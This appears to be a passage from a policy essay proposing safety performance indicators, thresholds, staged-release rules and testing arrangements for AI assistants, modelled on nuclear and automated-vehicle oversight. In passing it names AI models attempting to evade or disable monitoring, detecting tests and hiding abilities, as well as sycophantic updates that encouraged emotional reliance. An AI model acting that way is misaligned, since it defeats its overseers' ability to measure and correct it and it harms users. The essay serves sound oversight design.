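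### Safety performance indicators for automated vehicles

UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, bases indicators on each developer's own safety argument instead of a common list. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer then attaches safety performance indicators to the argument's claims.

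Suppose a developer argues in its safety case that a self-driving vehicle always detects pedestrians early enough to stop. An indicator could be the number of times per million miles that the vehicle detects a pedestrian later than the developer assumed. If that number exceeds its limit, the claim is wrong even if the vehicle has never hit anybody, and the developer has to correct the vehicle or the argument.

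UL 4600 does not set the limits, and manufacturers may choose different indicators, so a regulator cannot easily compare them. The NRC's indicators allow comparison, but a plant could be rated green on all 16 and still have a fault that none of them measures. A system for AI could combine the two approaches, with a core set of indicators for all developers and extra ones for the claims in each developer's safety argument. The EU Code of Practice already requires providers to state what would invalidate their argument, and an indicator with a limit is a precise way to do so.

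### An illustrative set of indicators

The next table applies these ideas to a general assistant that is about to reach 100 million users. The values are illustrative. A real developer would have to derive them from a risk tolerance and a risk model, and write a full specification for each metric.

| Hazard and type of indicator | Metric | Test | Threshold | Action if the result misses it | Responsible |
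|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users in crisis (risk) | Conversations in which the assistant makes matters worse | Scenarios by clinicians | Upper end of the 95% interval below 1% | Hold the release | Executive outside the product team |
| Emotional dependence (risk) | Replies that encourage reliance, per 100,000 | Replay of past conversations, then monitoring | Forecast below 10; rate in use below 30 | Add no users until retraining works | Head of user wellbeing |
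| Help with biological weapons (risk) | Increase in the share of novices who complete a harmless stand-in task | 400 novices, half of them with the model | Upper end of the interval below 10 percentage points | Hold the release | Outside evaluator reports to the government |
| Loss of human control (risk) | Attempts to evade or disable monitoring | No valid test yet | None yet | Until a test exists, give the model no access to its own code, monitoring or permissions | Head of safety research |
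| Misuse despite safeguards (control) | Attackers who succeed within 100 attempts | 300 paid attackers | At most 1 succeeds | Hold the release | Outside evaluator |
| Gaps in the filters (control) | Share of conversations the filters check | Marked test messages sent daily through every product and internal channel | At least 99.9% | Close the affected channel within a day | Head of security |
| Slow withdrawal (readiness) | Time until 99% of users are back on the previous model | Unannounced drill | 4 hours | Add no users until a drill succeeds | Head of operations |
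| Missed warnings (readiness) | Serious reports that a trained person reviews within 24 hours | Monthly check that includes planted reports | At least 95% | Add no users until a month meets the limit | Head of user support |

The two control indicators cover different failures, because even strong filters give no protection in conversations they don't check. Anthropic's filters, for example, did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. If 100 million users each had one conversation a day, 99.9% coverage would still leave 100,000 conversations unchecked daily.

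The withdrawal drill resembles the NRC's emergency drills. At 100 million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 would cause up to 10,000 bad conversations during a 24-hour rollback, compared with about 1,700 during a four-hour one. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took roughly 24 hours. Developers can measure rollback time before release without predicting how the model will behave, so readiness indicators are among the easiest to adopt.

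### Rules for deciding

**Vetoes.** Failing any one of the indicators for users in crisis, biological weapons or misuse is enough to block release, because a good average could hide a dangerous result. A poor result on emotional dependence, withdrawal time or missed warnings only stops the assistant from adding users, and a gap in the filters only closes the affected channel. As in the Action Matrix, several lesser failures at once could lead to a stricter response, such as a return to the previous stage of release.

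Letting any one failed test veto a release would also block some acceptable models. If each of the seven tests in the table had a 5% chance of failing an acceptable model, and the errors were independent, about 30% of acceptable models would fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁷). Developers will therefore want to repeat failed tests, but unlimited repeats would let dangerous models pass by chance. A dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The rules could allow one repeat with new test cases and require the developer to combine both results.

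**Safety margins.** In the biology test, suppose 14 of the 200 novices without the model complete the task, and 22 of the 200 with it. The increase is 4 percentage points, and the upper end of the interval is just under the threshold of 10, so the model passes. With 24 successes it would fail. The interval accounts only for chance differences between groups of novices, not for users becoming more skilled or better tools appearing after the release. If the risk model puts the dangerous level at 15 points, the threshold leaves a margin of 5 for such changes. The developer could check this margin by retesting older models after six months to see how much more they help users.

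In a staged release, the developer starts with few users and adds more only if the results stay within limits. The table shows what the developer could detect in one week at each stage if every user had one conversation a day and monitoring caught every failure.

| Users | Conversations in a week | 95% upper limit if no failures occur | Expected failures at a rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
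| 10,000 | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 7 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 7 |
| 10 million | 70 million | 1 in 23 million | 70 |
| 100 million | 700 million | 1 in 230 million | 700 |

A stopping rule sets the number of failures that ends a stage. Suppose the developer accepts one failure in a million and decides to stop the second stage at the 13th failure. A model that fails at exactly the accepted rate would have about a 3% chance of reaching 13 failures within the week. The chance would be 64% at twice that rate and about 98% at three times the rate. The team can check the total every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the total never falls.

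One-week stages would miss harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence. Early users may also differ from later ones, for example by being more experienced or less vulnerable. To detect slow harms, the developer could keep a randomly chosen group on the old model for several months and compare their wellbeing with that of users on the new model.

A test result should expire when the system changes or after a set time. The NRC's scram rate covers only the last four quarters and its drill results the last eight, so old successes drop out. For an AI system, a result could expire after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its system prompt, its tools or its safeguards. Running every test after every small update would be expensive, but the GPT-4o case shows that a small update can matter. A developer could run a short version of each test on every update, and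 the full version if the short one shows a change.

Indicators can also become outdated. In January 2025, the NRC replaced its indicator for the reliability of warning sirens with one for the readiness of emergency facilities and equipment.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries linked to a chatbot. A leading indicator, such as filter coverage or drill results, changes while there is still time to act. Lagging indicators are usually closer to what people care about, but a system that relied on them alone could respond only after people had been harmed.

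User forums can provide an early signal. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a large Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, could have detected the increase in emotional engagement by October 2024, almost six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became widely discussed in April 2025, following the sycophantic update.

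The signal appeared before the news coverage, but by then people had been using the released model for about five months. The analysis was also retrospective, so the researchers knew which trend would matter. A team that followed hundreds of topics in real time would see many increases that didn't turn into problems. PuLSE would be more convincing if somebody published its warnings now and later counted how many proved right.

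Counts of forum posts also need a denominator. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found that Reddit posts about AI harms kept increasing over 18 months, partly because more people were using AI, and jumped after some releases and updates. If posts about dependence double while the number of users triples, the rate per user falls by a third. The study therefore reports some trends both as counts and as shares of all posts it collected.

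Forums can reveal problems that developers don't test for. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites research in which users described gradually becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot, and feeling distressed when one refused to continue. Standard safety benchmarks don't cover either problem. People who post are not typical users, so a rise in posts about a problem is a better reason to start a survey than to withdraw a model.

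A survey can follow the same people over time, as *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) did with 114 participants for more than a year. Their average self-assessed dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, and 41% reported an increase. Both positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened over the same period, so tracking only strong feelings about AI might have missed the growing dependence. The average was still near the bottom of the scale, and the sample is too small to estimate how many of 100 million users have a serious problem.

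### Using incidents to correct forecasts

Data from real use can show how far to trust the next forecast. OpenAI's replay of old conversations, for example, underestimated by a factor of three how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance. A developer with similar results that wanted to stay below 30 in use should therefore require a forecast below 10 for its next model:

limit for the forecast = limit in use / (actual rate / forecast rate)

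This is why the illustrative table has two figures. One release is very little evidence, so the developer should update the factor after each release. If the actual rates for the next three models were 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 times the forecasts, the developer could reasonably raise the forecast limit from 10 to 20, provided the test had not changed.

Incident reports alone give a poor estimate of the actual rate, because most users never report problems and press coverage can cause a sudden rise in reports. A method ecologists use to count wild animals could improve the estimate by combining two incomplete sources. Suppose monitoring software finds 200 serious cases in a month, users report 50, and ten cases appear in both sets. The software found ten of the users' 50 cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all cases, the total is about 1,000. This assumes that the two sources are independent. If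 both mainly catch the most obvious cases, the true total is higher.

Near misses are also useful because they are more common than disasters. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a proposal for US legislation, recommends mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents and a separate, protected channel for sharing near misses and warning signs. Protection matters because a company that expects punishment for every report will look less hard for problems. Similarly, the NRC now generally reserves fines for violations such as wilful misreporting or discrimination against workers who raise safety concerns, and responds to most poor results with inspections and orders.

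### What to standardise

Definitions are the strongest candidates for standardisation, because a failure rate per reply is not comparable with one per conversation. A standard should also set the main steps of each test, the checks on graders and a report format that includes the number of trials, the uncertainty and any departure from the method.

The exact test questions should vary and stay secret, or developers could train their models on them. Evaluators should also be free to choose how they elicit a model's abilities, because a fixed method would soon be out of date. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends balancing standardisation with adaptation to different languages, cultures and uses. A crisis test translated word for word from English, for example, could miss the ways people hint at suicide in Korean. The article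 adds that companies which build products on a model may need different tests from the company that trained it.

Thresholds are the hardest part to standardise. A common limit makes sense for severe harms to the public, because the victims did not choose the developer. For other harms, the right limit depends on the use. A children's hospital may need a much stricter limit on bad medical advice than a company that offers a coding assistant. Under an NRC principle, crossing any threshold of the same level should have a similar meaning and lead to a similar range of actions. An AI standard could apply this principle by defining what "yellow" means in terms of harm and letting each sector work out the matching test score.

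Common methods would also save money. Microsoft wants governments to agree on compatible test specifications and qualifications for evaluators, so that one country can accept another's assessment if the methods are equivalent. But every country could then end up relying on the same flawed test. Governments could reduce that risk by having a second team measure the most important hazards with a different method.

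### Who should measure?

Developers know their models best and can test them every day, but they lose money when a release fails. Independent evaluators have less reason to overlook a bad result, although they often depend on the developer for access and payment. Governments can use classified knowledge about weapons and can compel cooperation, but they need skilled staff and protection from political pressure.

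Nuclear oversight combines these roles, since operators produce the data and NRC inspectors check it. For AI, the developer could run all the routine tests, an outside evaluator could repeat a random sample of them, and the government could test for the most severe hazards. Some details would have to stay secret. The NRC does not publish detailed security results for nuclear plants, and an AI regulator could publish whether a model passed a biology test without publishing the questions.

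Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. If each company writes its own standards, the six audits may be impossible to compare.

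On 8 December 2026, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside testing by developers and independent evaluators. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous. Smith compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration vets and approves drugs, according to *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed the emerging consensus on mandatory testing. OpenAI supports independent testing but is more cautious about letting the government block releases, according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*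 (Giella, 2026).

There are good reasons for caution. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the government division that assesses new AI systems is tiny, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the division's independence. A small office could delay safe models or miss dangerous ones, and a politically controlled one could favour some companies over others.

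The government has also intervened without clear rules. In June 2026, it used export-control law to have two Anthropic models withdrawn worldwide, and it later pressed OpenAI to delay another release. Smith himself complains of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" in The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not been published.

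These objections concern secrecy, staffing and independence more than testing itself. Officials already influence releases. A law with public indicators and limits could reduce their discretion, because a company could see which threshold its model had missed and challenge the result. The law would still need enough experts to apply it and an agency that politicians cannot easily direct.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can reliably withdraw them. Microsoft's proposal would exempt these models so that smaller developers do not face rules they cannot meet. An exemption based on the model's capabilities or the developer's size would protect small companies while still requiring tests of a powerful open-weight model from a large company.

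### From missing tests to research priorities

An indicator system can also show researchers what to work on. In the illustrative set, the row for loss of control has a hazard and a metric but no valid test, partly because models can often detect when they are being tested. Keeping the row in the set makes this gap visible, and the temporary restriction gives the developer a practical reason to fund research into a valid test.

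Several of Casper and Mindermann's priorities would fill such gaps. They call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and might hide its abilities or aims. They also want studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and agent benchmarks that better match real-world reliability. For open-weight models, they want tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to cause harm.

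A research goal is clearer if it states the conditions a new test has to meet. The biology test in the illustrative set needs 400 novices and could take months, so a developer could not repeat it for every update. A useful goal, again with invented figures, would be to develop a two-week computer test that predicts the laboratory result to within 3 percentage points on at least five models. Researchers would know when they had succeeded, and the developer would know when it could rely on the shorter test.

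Funders could prioritize the tests most likely to change a decision. If the estimated harm from one hazard is far below its limit, a more precise test will probably not affect the release. If the estimate for another hazard ranges from half its limit to ten times it, a better test could determine whether millions of people get access to the model.

Some gaps need action more than research. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature. They see the main problems as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that survive tampering. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. An indicator system should therefore distinguish hazards that have no valid test from those that have a good test developers don't use. Researchers can work on the missing tests, but a regulator, a customer or a developer's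 own management has to insist on the unused ones.
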